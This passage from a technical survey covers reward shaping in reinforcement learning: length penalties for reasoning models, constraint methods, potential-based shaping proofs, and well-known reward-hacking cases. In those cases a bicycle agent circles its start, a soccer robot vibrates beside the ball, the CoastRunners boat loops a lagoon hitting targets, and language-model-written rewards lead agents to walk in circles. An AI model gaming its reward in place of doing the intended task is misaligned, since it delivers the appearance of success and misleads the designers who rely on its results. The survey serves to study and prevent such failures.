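Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at length, and every token takes computing time. A length penalty is a step penalty with one token as the step. If it applies to every answer, it creates the quitting problem again. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.05, and a hard problem takes 8,000 tokens. A model that solves it 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it would do better to give a wrong answer immediately, for a reward of almost 0.

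The usual formula penalises only correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives it, with λ as the penalty per token and L as the length, as

R = 1 − λL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

With the same numbers, the attempt now has an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so guessing is no longer better unless the guess is often right. But the model can still increase its expected reward by giving up some accuracy. If it halved its reasoning to 4,000 tokens and its success rate fell to 25%, its expected reward would rise to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

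*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers accuracy, and it names two faults: a diluted length baseline and a mismatch between penalty and difficulty. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how both can arise. Hard problems need longer answers, so correct answers to them lose more reward. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.975 at 500 tokens but only 0.6 at 8,000. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so they lower the average penalty in the group's baseline. This reduces the advantage of a correct answer of average length by λL(1−f), where λ is the penalty per token, L is the answer's length and f is the share of correct answers in the group. For a given length, the reduction is largest when few answers are correct. On an easy problem that the model always solves, correctness gives no signal, so the model can increase its reward only by shortening its answers.

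Penalties can greatly shorten a model's reasoning on easy problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The 7-billion-parameter model could shorten its reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly. The smaller model shortened its answers much less. The paper attributes the difference to the larger model's ability and the simplicity of the problems. It also warns that too strong a penalty makes accuracy collapse once answers become shorter than the model needs.

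A 90% cut in answer length on grade-school problems is weak evidence about competition problems such as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which may need thousands of tokens. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) therefore compares each correct answer only with other answers to the same problem. Its reward for a correct answer is 1 − α·σ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average for that problem, σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.82. This avoids penalising answers for the extra length that a harder problem requires, and any correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

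Even a relative penalty can reduce accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trained a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. It centred the length penalty on zero within each group of answers, so that only better accuracy could raise the group's total reward. The model still shortened its reasoning and became less accurate, because each update favoured shorter correct answers over longer ones. The researchers then penalised length only when the share of correct answers in a group reached a cutoff, and rewarded longer reasoning below it.

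Other methods adjust the penalty more gradually. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the model's success rate on the problem. With an exponent of 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets 10% of the full penalty. The penalty starts only near the maximum length, and answers that hit the limit unfinished always get the full penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also varies the penalty on correct answers with difficulty, but gives overlong answers a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. Two methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjust the penalty based on accuracy during training instead. Short-RL switches the penalty off when accuracy in a batch drops, and Su and Cardie's method adjusts the penalty's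 weight continuously.

Users can also choose the reasoning length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to answer correctly while keeping to a length stated in the prompt. Longer limits gave higher accuracy but required more computation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. Short reasoning can therefore be quite effective if the model has been trained for it.

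Discounting would shorten answers without an explicit penalty, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. With γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.45 at the first token if the answer is 8,000 tokens long, and 0.95 if it is 500. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 is unaffected. However, nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1, and researchers have hardly explored discounting.

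### Late penalties

An agent is less likely to quit if the full penalty applies only after it has learned the task. In the quitting example, multiplying the step penalty by 0.3 lowers the total penalty for an attempt from 40 to 12. The novice's expected return from trying is then +18, so the gradient favours trying. The multiplier can rise to 1 as the agent improves, provided that its success rate passes 40% before the full penalty applies.

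The ANYmal researchers used this method with the same starting factor of 0.3. They multiplied every penalty by it except the costs that expressed the objective itself, and after each training iteration they raised the factor to the power 0.997. It reached about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.77 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. They recommend choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot stands still during the first hundred iterations. Although the penalties were weaker early in training, the robot still learned to walk with less torque than the best existing controller, an average of 8.2 newton-metres compared with 11.7.

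*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking robots of many designs, combines a similar schedule with a floor. It adds up the rewards and penalties for each step and replaces any negative total with zero, so the robot never gains by ending an episode early to escape penalties. But all steps with negative totals then receive the same reward, so the robot gets no signal for making a very poor step slightly better.

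### Penalties as constraints

A fixed weight sets a price, such as 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and the designer has to guess what behaviour that price will produce. A constraint sets the desired level directly. The agent maximises its task return J while keeping an average cost C, such as answer length, at or below a limit d. The standard method trains the agent on

J − λ(C − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

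λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a small step size. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty gets stronger. When the cost falls below the limit, λ falls, and at zero the penalty disappears. Yang and colleagues describe a method called LEASH that controls the length of language models' answers in this way.

In the quitting example, a limit of 40 steps per episode would leave λ at zero, because an attempt takes exactly 40 steps. An attempt would then be worth 30 to the novice and quitting 0. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent could comply by attempting the task in half of its episodes, because the limit applies to the average. Limiting the average is also useful for a language model, which can answer easy problems briefly and use the tokens it saves on hard ones.

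A constraint controls only the cost the designer chose to measure. As Hao notes, a limit on collisions does not guarantee any distance from obstacles, so a policy that meets the limit in training may fail when the obstacles are larger. To get a safety margin, the designer has to include distance from obstacles in the cost.

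## Cases in games and robotics where shaped rewards displaced the goal

A few agents that collected rewards without doing their intended tasks have become standard examples in the literature. Authors often describe these cases inaccurately, and the details matter because different faults need different fixes.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), which is not a policy-gradient method. Sarsa(λ) estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.

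The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted by Klassen, attribute this to their own design, writing that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". An equal penalty for riding away would have made the net reward for each lap zero, as in the chain with a loop. The agent that eventually reached the goal, 1,000 metres from the start, used separate networks for balance and steering, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

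A rough calculation suggests that circling was not the best policy under the faulty reward, although authors usually present it that way. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, a bicycle circling far from the goal earns only about a third as much per metre as one heading straight for it, because on each lap of radius r it rides 2πr metres but gets only about 2r metres closer before losing them again. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up study by Randløv, uses a version of the simulation in which the bicycle travels 2.8 metres per second. At that speed the direct ride takes six minutes, and a circling bicycle needs about 19 minutes to earn the same reward.

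Circling therefore earns more reward than riding straight only over a horizon of many minutes. The follow-up study used γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or less than two minutes even if each step lasts a second. If the first experiments used a similar discount factor, riding straight was the better policy under the shaped reward too. In that case, the agent had more likely settled into a local optimum, perhaps because it is easier to balance in a steady turn than in a straight line. The missing penalty would still matter, since adding it would have made circling less rewarding.

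The circles were 40 to 100 metres across and centred on the start, and the total reward from circling is infinite only without discounting. The retelling by Forbes and colleagues instead describes small circles that earned infinite reward for moving near the goal.

### The soccer robot

David Andre and Astro Teller were training a robot to play soccer. Because possession of the ball is important, they added a reward for touching it. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could. Ng, Harada and Russell heard this story from Andre and Teller and described it briefly in their 1999 paper on potential-based shaping. Their account leaves out the learning algorithm, any measurements and how the trainers fixed the problem.

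Dribbling also involves many touches, so the trainers could not have distinguished it from vibrating by counting touches. They could have rewarded only the first touch after an opponent had the ball. That would have stopped the vibration, but a robot could then have earned more reward by losing the ball and winning it back.

### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, but the reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20% higher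 on average than human players.

The agent would have looked successful from its score alone, but the boat's behaviour showed that it had failed. The agent outscored people who play the game normally, so the fault was in the reward, not the learning. OpenAI does not name the algorithm or report a corrected version of the agent, but it suggests general remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations and feedback.

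DeepMind (2020) describes the points for the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This describes the effect reasonably well, but the points came from the game itself. Its designers had chosen them to entertain human players, who already understand that they are supposed to race. OpenAI gave the agent no separate reward for finishing, so lowering the weight of the points, the usual first remedy for a bad shaping reward, would have achieved nothing.

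Forbes and colleagues write that the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to crash into obstacles repeatedly. OpenAI's account does mention crashes, but the agent earned its points by hitting targets. A designer who relied on the retelling might add a penalty for crashing, and the boat could then crash less but still circle the lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

### The upturned brick

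In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They used a version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose policy outputs one action in each state instead of a probability for every action. To encourage lifting, they tried a reward that increased with the height of the brick's bottom face.

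The arm earned the height reward by turning the brick over, so that its bottom face was on top. If both bricks are the same size, the bottom face of an upturned brick on the table is about as high as that of a correctly stacked one, so both positions earn about the same reward. Turning a brick over is also much easier than stacking it. Measuring the height of the brick's centre would have removed this shortcut, although the arm could still have earned the reward by holding the brick in the air. The researchers eventually trained the arm to stack by combining rewards for the stages of the task and starting some episodes with part of the work already done.

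### Novelty bonuses

Designers of game-playing agents often add a bonus for reaching situations that the agent cannot yet predict. The bonus should fade as the agent learns about its surroundings, but it never fades for something random. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a television showing random images into a simulated maze. Forbes and colleagues write that the agent, trained with PPO, could become "addicted" to watching the screen. They also cite a programmer, Whidden, who unintentionally ran into a version of the problem in 2023 while training an agent to play Pokémon, where parts of the scenery change unpredictably.

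Random network distillation (RND) is less vulnerable to this problem. It gives the agent a bonus when a second network fails to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, so the prediction target is deterministic. However, RND agents can become risk-seeking once they have used up the easy bonuses.

Wang and colleagues measured how much an RND bonus can interfere with a task. In a small version of their key-and-door task, PPO succeeded in 99.8% of final episodes without a bonus and 100% with an RND bonus at a weight of 0.01. The success rate fell to about 15% at a weight of 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. In a larger version, where the agent needed help with exploration, none of the three weights raised the success rate above 1%. A weight that sharply lowers success on one task can therefore still be too low to help with another.

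### Reward functions written by language models

The generated reward that led an agent to walk in circles came from a larger experiment by Wang and colleagues. Most of the tasks were in grid worlds where the agent succeeds only after completing several steps in the right order. For each task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function in Python from a description of the task, and a PPO agent then trained on it for 3,000 episodes. They repeated this ten times per task and compared the results with training on the task reward alone and on handwritten shaping rewards. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes.

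| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key, door and goal, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Maze with a hidden key | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
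| Crossing past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In two further grid tasks, no method succeeded in more than 1% of episodes. The first attempts helped in four of the nine tasks and did harm in three. The agent could already solve those three at least a quarter of the time without shaping, so it could learn from the task reward, and a misleading reward could lower its performance further.

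In the large key-and-door task, success depended mostly on the reward function. The success rates of the ten first attempts averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so most runs must have either almost always succeeded or almost always failed. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated reward functions and five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward function, so training again on a bad one is unlikely to help in this task.

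The generated code had two common faults. One was that small, repeated rewards added up to more than the reward for finishing, as with the bonus for every forward action. The other was errors about the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action, which made the code reward something other than the intended behavior. Bonuses too small to have an effect were rarer. The errors about the environment were largely avoidable. When the prompt fully described the actions and the available data, none of the accepted functions used an invalid action or an undocumented field.

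### Diagnosis and repair

To repair a reward function, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and applied simple rules to the results. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, the program warned of possible reward hacking. If both numbers were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version. It could revise the code up to three times before the full training run.

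The table shows a big improvement in the large key-and-door task and the corridor. Extra training does not explain it. Agents trained with the model's first reward functions for 4,500 episodes, the same total as the repair process used, succeeded in only 57.9% of episodes in the key-and-door task and 54.8% in the corridor.

Another experiment varied the information the model received when it revised its code. All three versions included the numerical results of the trial run.

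| Additional information | Key, door and goal, large grid | Corridor with a key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| A general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The list and warnings about this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In the corridor, most of the improvement came from the general list. The warnings about the particular run may have helped further, but the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

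If most of the benefit comes from the list, the model could be given it from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same two tasks. With the list and a full description of the environment in the first prompt, Opus 5's first attempts led to success rates of 91.1% in the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor, compared with 79.2% and 52.1% for Haiku. Repair then raised Opus 5 to 99.9% on both tasks. Across the six combinations of model and task, the effect of repair ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A good first prompt therefore seems to prevent many of the faults that repair would otherwise fix.

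Automatic diagnosis can also damage a good reward function. In two simulated locomotion tasks, a runner and a one-legged hopper, the program recorded every episode as unsuccessful because these tasks have no definition of success. Since the rewards were high, the rule flagged reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of its reward function in response. The hopper ended with an average return of 525, while an agent trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Replacing the rule with one that checked whether returns were rising stopped the false warnings but did not produce a reliable improvement. Comparing shaped return with success works only if the designer can measure success separately.

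### Comparing the cases

| Case | What earned the reward | What the agent did | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Circled the start | Sarsa(λ) |
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Vibrated beside it | Not reported |
| CoastRunners boat | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon | Not reported |
| Robot arm | Height of the brick's bottom face | Turned the brick over | DDPG |
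| Maze with a television | Unpredictable images | Watched the screen | PPO |
| Key, door and goal | Moving forward | Walked in circles | PPO |

Five of the six agents could earn the same reward repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. The sixth, the robot arm, needed only one wrong movement to put the brick in a position that scored as well as the right one. Limiting how often the arm could earn the height reward would not have helped it distinguish the two positions.

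All six rewards measured something that usually accompanies success, but some were more closely tied to it than others. Riding towards the goal is real progress, and the bicycle's reward failed only because the agent could undo that progress without penalty. Penalizing movement away from the goal fixes this kind of problem. Touching a ball or moving forward, however, may not be progress at all. An equal penalty for moving away from the ball, for example, would not teach a robot to pass or shoot. For such rewards, the designer has to measure something closer to the goal.

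These failures can also occur without a policy gradient, as in the bicycle case, where the agent learned action values with Sarsa(λ). Any algorithm that optimizes shaped return can produce a policy that neglects the task. These cases do not show whether policy-gradient methods are more or less prone to this, because none of them compares two algorithms on the same faulty reward.

### The selection problem

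These cases are known because someone noticed a failure and chose to report it. Most designers probably change a bad reward without mentioning it. Two of the cases appear as asides in papers about systems that eventually worked. If Randløv and Alstrøm had left out their first experiments, readers would have seen their bicycle work as a success for shaping.

Successful shaping gets much less attention as an example of shaping. Forbes and colleagues note that shaped rewards contributed to some of the best results in complex games, including Dota 2, a team strategy game in which OpenAI's agents beat the world champions in 2019. People remember that result as a victory in a game rather than a lesson about rewards, which is how they remember the boat. Failures are therefore heavily overrepresented among famous shaping stories, so these stories don't show how often shaping fails.

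The anecdotes also leave out undramatic failures. A boat on fire is easy to spot, but a robot that takes a route two steps longer than necessary, or a walker that uses slightly more energy than it should, may look competent. Its designer would not notice the loss without a second agent for comparison. The number of failures could therefore be higher than the anecdotes suggest, even though the share of failures among all uses of shaping is probably lower than they suggest.

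A better estimate needs a set of tasks chosen in advance, with every result reported. The nine grid worlds come close to this. Hand-written shaping clearly improved success in four of them and changed it by less than two percentage points in another four. In the ninth, a world of four connected rooms, success fell from 27.2% to 17.7%, which shows that careful human designers can also do harm with shaping. These proportions apply only to small grid worlds, PPO and one set of hand-written rewards, and most of the tasks have obvious intermediate steps to reward.

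## Potential-based shaping: the theorem and its conditions

A shaping reward can fail by changing which policy is best, or by leading the agent into a local optimum. A designer can rule out the first failure by building the shaping reward from a potential Φ, a number assigned to each state that is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, its shaping reward is the discounted change in potential:

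F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this kind of shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any task. They also proved the converse, that any other form of F can make the learned optimum wrong for some combination of transitions and task reward. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a result similar to the first in operations research in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

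### Proof by adding up the rewards

Suppose an episode starts in state s₀, lasts N steps and ends in state e. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(e) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(e) − Φ(s₀)

where sₙ₋₁ is the state before the last step. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. In tasks that never end, the term γᴺΦ(e) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies, the potential is bounded.

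The expected shaped return of every policy is therefore its expected task return minus the same constant, the average potential of the starting state:

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

In the five-cell corridor, let cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and let the stairwell and the charging station have a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, four routes from cell 2 compare as follows.

| Route | Shaping rewards | Shaping return | Task return | Shaped return |
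|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the station | +0.175, −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| One step left, then to the station | −0.275, +0.2, +0.175, −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.729 | 0.229 |
| Into the stairwell | −0.275, −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever | +0.175, −0.3, repeated | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The robot gets an early reward for approaching the station and loses it at the last step, where the shaping reward of −0.75 reduces the task reward of 1 to 0.25. Pacing now earns the same total reward as falling down the stairs.

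The cancellation happens within each episode, so the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the 1999 theorem's guarantee from policies that observe the full state to those that observe only part of it.

### The repaired chain

In the chain example, the step from s4 to the goal has a reward of 100 and every other move has a reward of −1. A bonus of 3 for each forward move let the agent gain reward by stepping back and forth. Klassen fixes this by giving s1, s2, s3 and s4 potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Without discounting, a forward move then earns −1 + 3 = 2, a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4, and the last step earns 100 + 9 − 9 = 100.

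Going straight to the goal still earns 106. One step forward and one back now loses 2, as it did before shaping. An agent that makes 107 such loops before going to the goal earns a total of −108, compared with 213 under the faulty bonus.

The repair also works with discounting if the shaping reward includes γ and the goal has potential 0. Because s1 also has potential 0, every policy's shaped return then equals its task return, so the loop is not profitable at any horizon.

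### Proof from the Bellman equation

The second proof looks at one state at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions available afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again inside the expectation:

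Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as the action value. For γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value under the shaped reward. Subtracting Φ(s) doesn't change which action is best, because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state.

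The value of any policy under the shaped reward is likewise V(s) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value at a given state by the same amount, so the gap between any policy and the best one stays the same. A policy within 0.05 of the best possible shaped return is also within 0.05 of the best possible task return. Training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, so a guarantee that covered only the optimum would be much less useful. Advantages are also unchanged.

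The equation also implies that V*, the value function of the best policy, is an ideal potential. With Φ = V*, the best policy has a value of zero in every state of the shaped task. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1, 2 and 3. Every move to the right then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, including the step into the station. Moving left gives −0.171 from cell 2 and −0.81 from cell 1. The robot can therefore choose the best move from the immediate reward alone, without planning ahead. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate of V*.

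### What the converse says

The converse applies when the designer knows neither the transitions nor the task reward. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and the shaping reward is 0.2 higher for the first action. A potential depends only on the states, so it cannot produce this difference. If the task reward is 0.1 higher for the second action, the second is the better choice, but the shaped reward is 0.1 higher for the first. A similar argument works for loops, as in the chain, where a bonus of 3 per lap outweighed a loss of 2.

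These tasks are built to defeat a particular shaping reward, and the converse doesn't imply that the reward would fail in every task. Ng and colleagues say that other transformations may lead to worse policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus of 0.01 for each move to the right is not potential-based, yet walking straight to the station remains the best policy. The proof also depends on an assumption about which transitions are possible. *Reward Shaping* notes that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

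Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program. Its variables are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. A potential-based reward adds only a constant to the objective, because the terms containing these variables cancel. With other shaping rewards, they generally don't cancel unless the designer fits the reward to the environment's transition probabilities. In a task that never ends, a shaping reward that averages to the same constant for every state and action would also leave the best policy unchanged.

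For a single known task, the requirement is weaker. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that every policy that maximises the intermediate rewards also maximises the final outcome if and only if, at every point in an episode, the best actions for the intermediate rewards are among the best for the outcome. "Best" refers to the total reward from that point on, so checking each step's score separately is not enough. Unlike the potential-based form, this condition cannot be verified without knowing the best actions.

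The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state, action and next state, so it covers one-time bonuses only if the state records which ones the agent has received.

### How much faster agents learn

Ng and colleagues tested their method in a square grid in which the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. According to Klassen, each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. Random moves cancel out on average, so an attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress. A reasonable estimate of the value function is therefore

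Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. In a 10 by 10 grid, the starting corner is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. The experiments compared Φ₀, half of Φ₀ and no shaping.

A short calculation shows why both potentials should help. The table gives the average immediate reward for one attempted move from an interior cell of the grid.

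| Attempted move | No shaping | Half of Φ₀ | Φ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

Without shaping, good and bad moves receive the same immediate reward, so the agent has to find the goal before it can learn the difference. With Φ₀, the shaped reward for good moves averages zero, as it would with the ideal potential. Half of Φ₀ is off from the value function by a factor of two, but it still distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

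The second experiment added numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order, 1 to 4, before going to the goal. The state recorded how many it had collected. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The task has five legs, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t were 40, the potential would start at −36 and rise by 8 with each flag, so each flag would bring a one-time shaping reward of 8. These bonuses cannot make a detour worthwhile, because every route that completes the task collects the same total. Ng and colleagues also tried a second, more finely tuned estimate.

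The agents with shaping learned faster in the learning curves that Klassen reproduces from both experiments. However, the grid had no walls, so the Manhattan distance equaled the shortest path length, and the potential was close to ideal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect with PPO in a harder setting. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. It saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area around itself, and the map changed every episode. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the lava. The researchers trained ten agents per condition and compared the areas under their learning curves, which are larger when an agent learns sooner.

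With the shortest-path potential, the area was 0.27 to 0.39 larger than with no shaping or with the straight-line potential. The differences were statistically significant for both view sizes, though the weakest was only barely so. The straight-line potential gave no detectable advantage over no shaping. Both potentials preserve the best policy, so the difference comes from how well each guides the agent past an obstacle.

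They also tried a bonus that rewarded every increase in potential but did not penalise decreases, which was also the fault in the bicycle's reward. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two cells forever would have a discounted return of about 2.0 under this bonus, while reaching the goal earns at most 1 in task reward.

An agent trained with a correct potential can still get stuck in a local optimum. In a version of the grid with an ordinary wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view moved in loops and never learned the task, even though looping was not optimal under their reward.

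### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some algorithms potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. His proof is for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

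Wiewiora compares two agents. The first starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. The proof is by induction. At the start, neither agent has changed its estimates. Suppose the changes have been equal so far, and write Q for the first agent's current estimates. The error that the first agent corrects is

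r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent has no shaping reward, but its estimates are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two expressions are equal, so the next change is equal too.

For example, suppose a robot in the corridor steps from cell 2, with potential 0.5, to cell 3, with potential 0.75, and γ = 0.9. If all its estimates start at 0, the shaping reward gives it an error of 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. If its estimates start at 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.75 in cell 3, it has the same error without any shaping reward.

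Both agents also behave alike. Their estimates differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, and most ways of choosing actions depend only on differences between estimates. Two examples are always taking the action with the highest estimate, and usually taking that action but occasionally a random one. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and related methods.

With a table of values, a designer can therefore enter the potentials as initial values and leave the reward unchanged. Shaping remains useful with a neural network, whose initial outputs are harder to set state by state. The equivalence also shows that a potential can slow learning. Initial values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

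Because the potential is in effect added to the agent's initial values, even the ideal potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent in a 25 by 25 grid with Φ = V*. With initial values of 0, which are exactly right for the best actions, the agent quickly learned the route. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, the estimate for each action falls once the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action it tries can look better than the untested ones, so the agent repeats that action even when it is wrong.

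As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts the reward for each ordinary step without changing the best policy, but it changes the reward for the final step by the full constant. The shift can therefore make all endings, including the goal, look good or make them all look bad.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A state potential can mark a cell as promising, but it can't directly recommend a move. In 2003, researchers extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action, with the shaping reward

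F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is about to choose. The optimal action value under the shaped reward is therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the action with the highest value may no longer be the right one.

In cell 2 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729. To recommend moving right, the designer gives it a potential of 0.5 and gives moving left a potential of 0. The agent then learns shaped values of 0.4 for moving right and 0.729 for moving left, so moving left wrongly appears better. To correct this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, which restores the values to 0.9 and 0.729. A policy-gradient method applies the correction to the weight on each action instead.

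A second version avoids the correction. Its shaping reward is the potential of the current state and action minus 1/γ times the potential of the previous state and action. From any step onward, the sum of these rewards then depends on the previous action, which the agent can no longer change. However, the reward depends on two successive steps, so the current state and action no longer determine it.

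### Matching the discount factor

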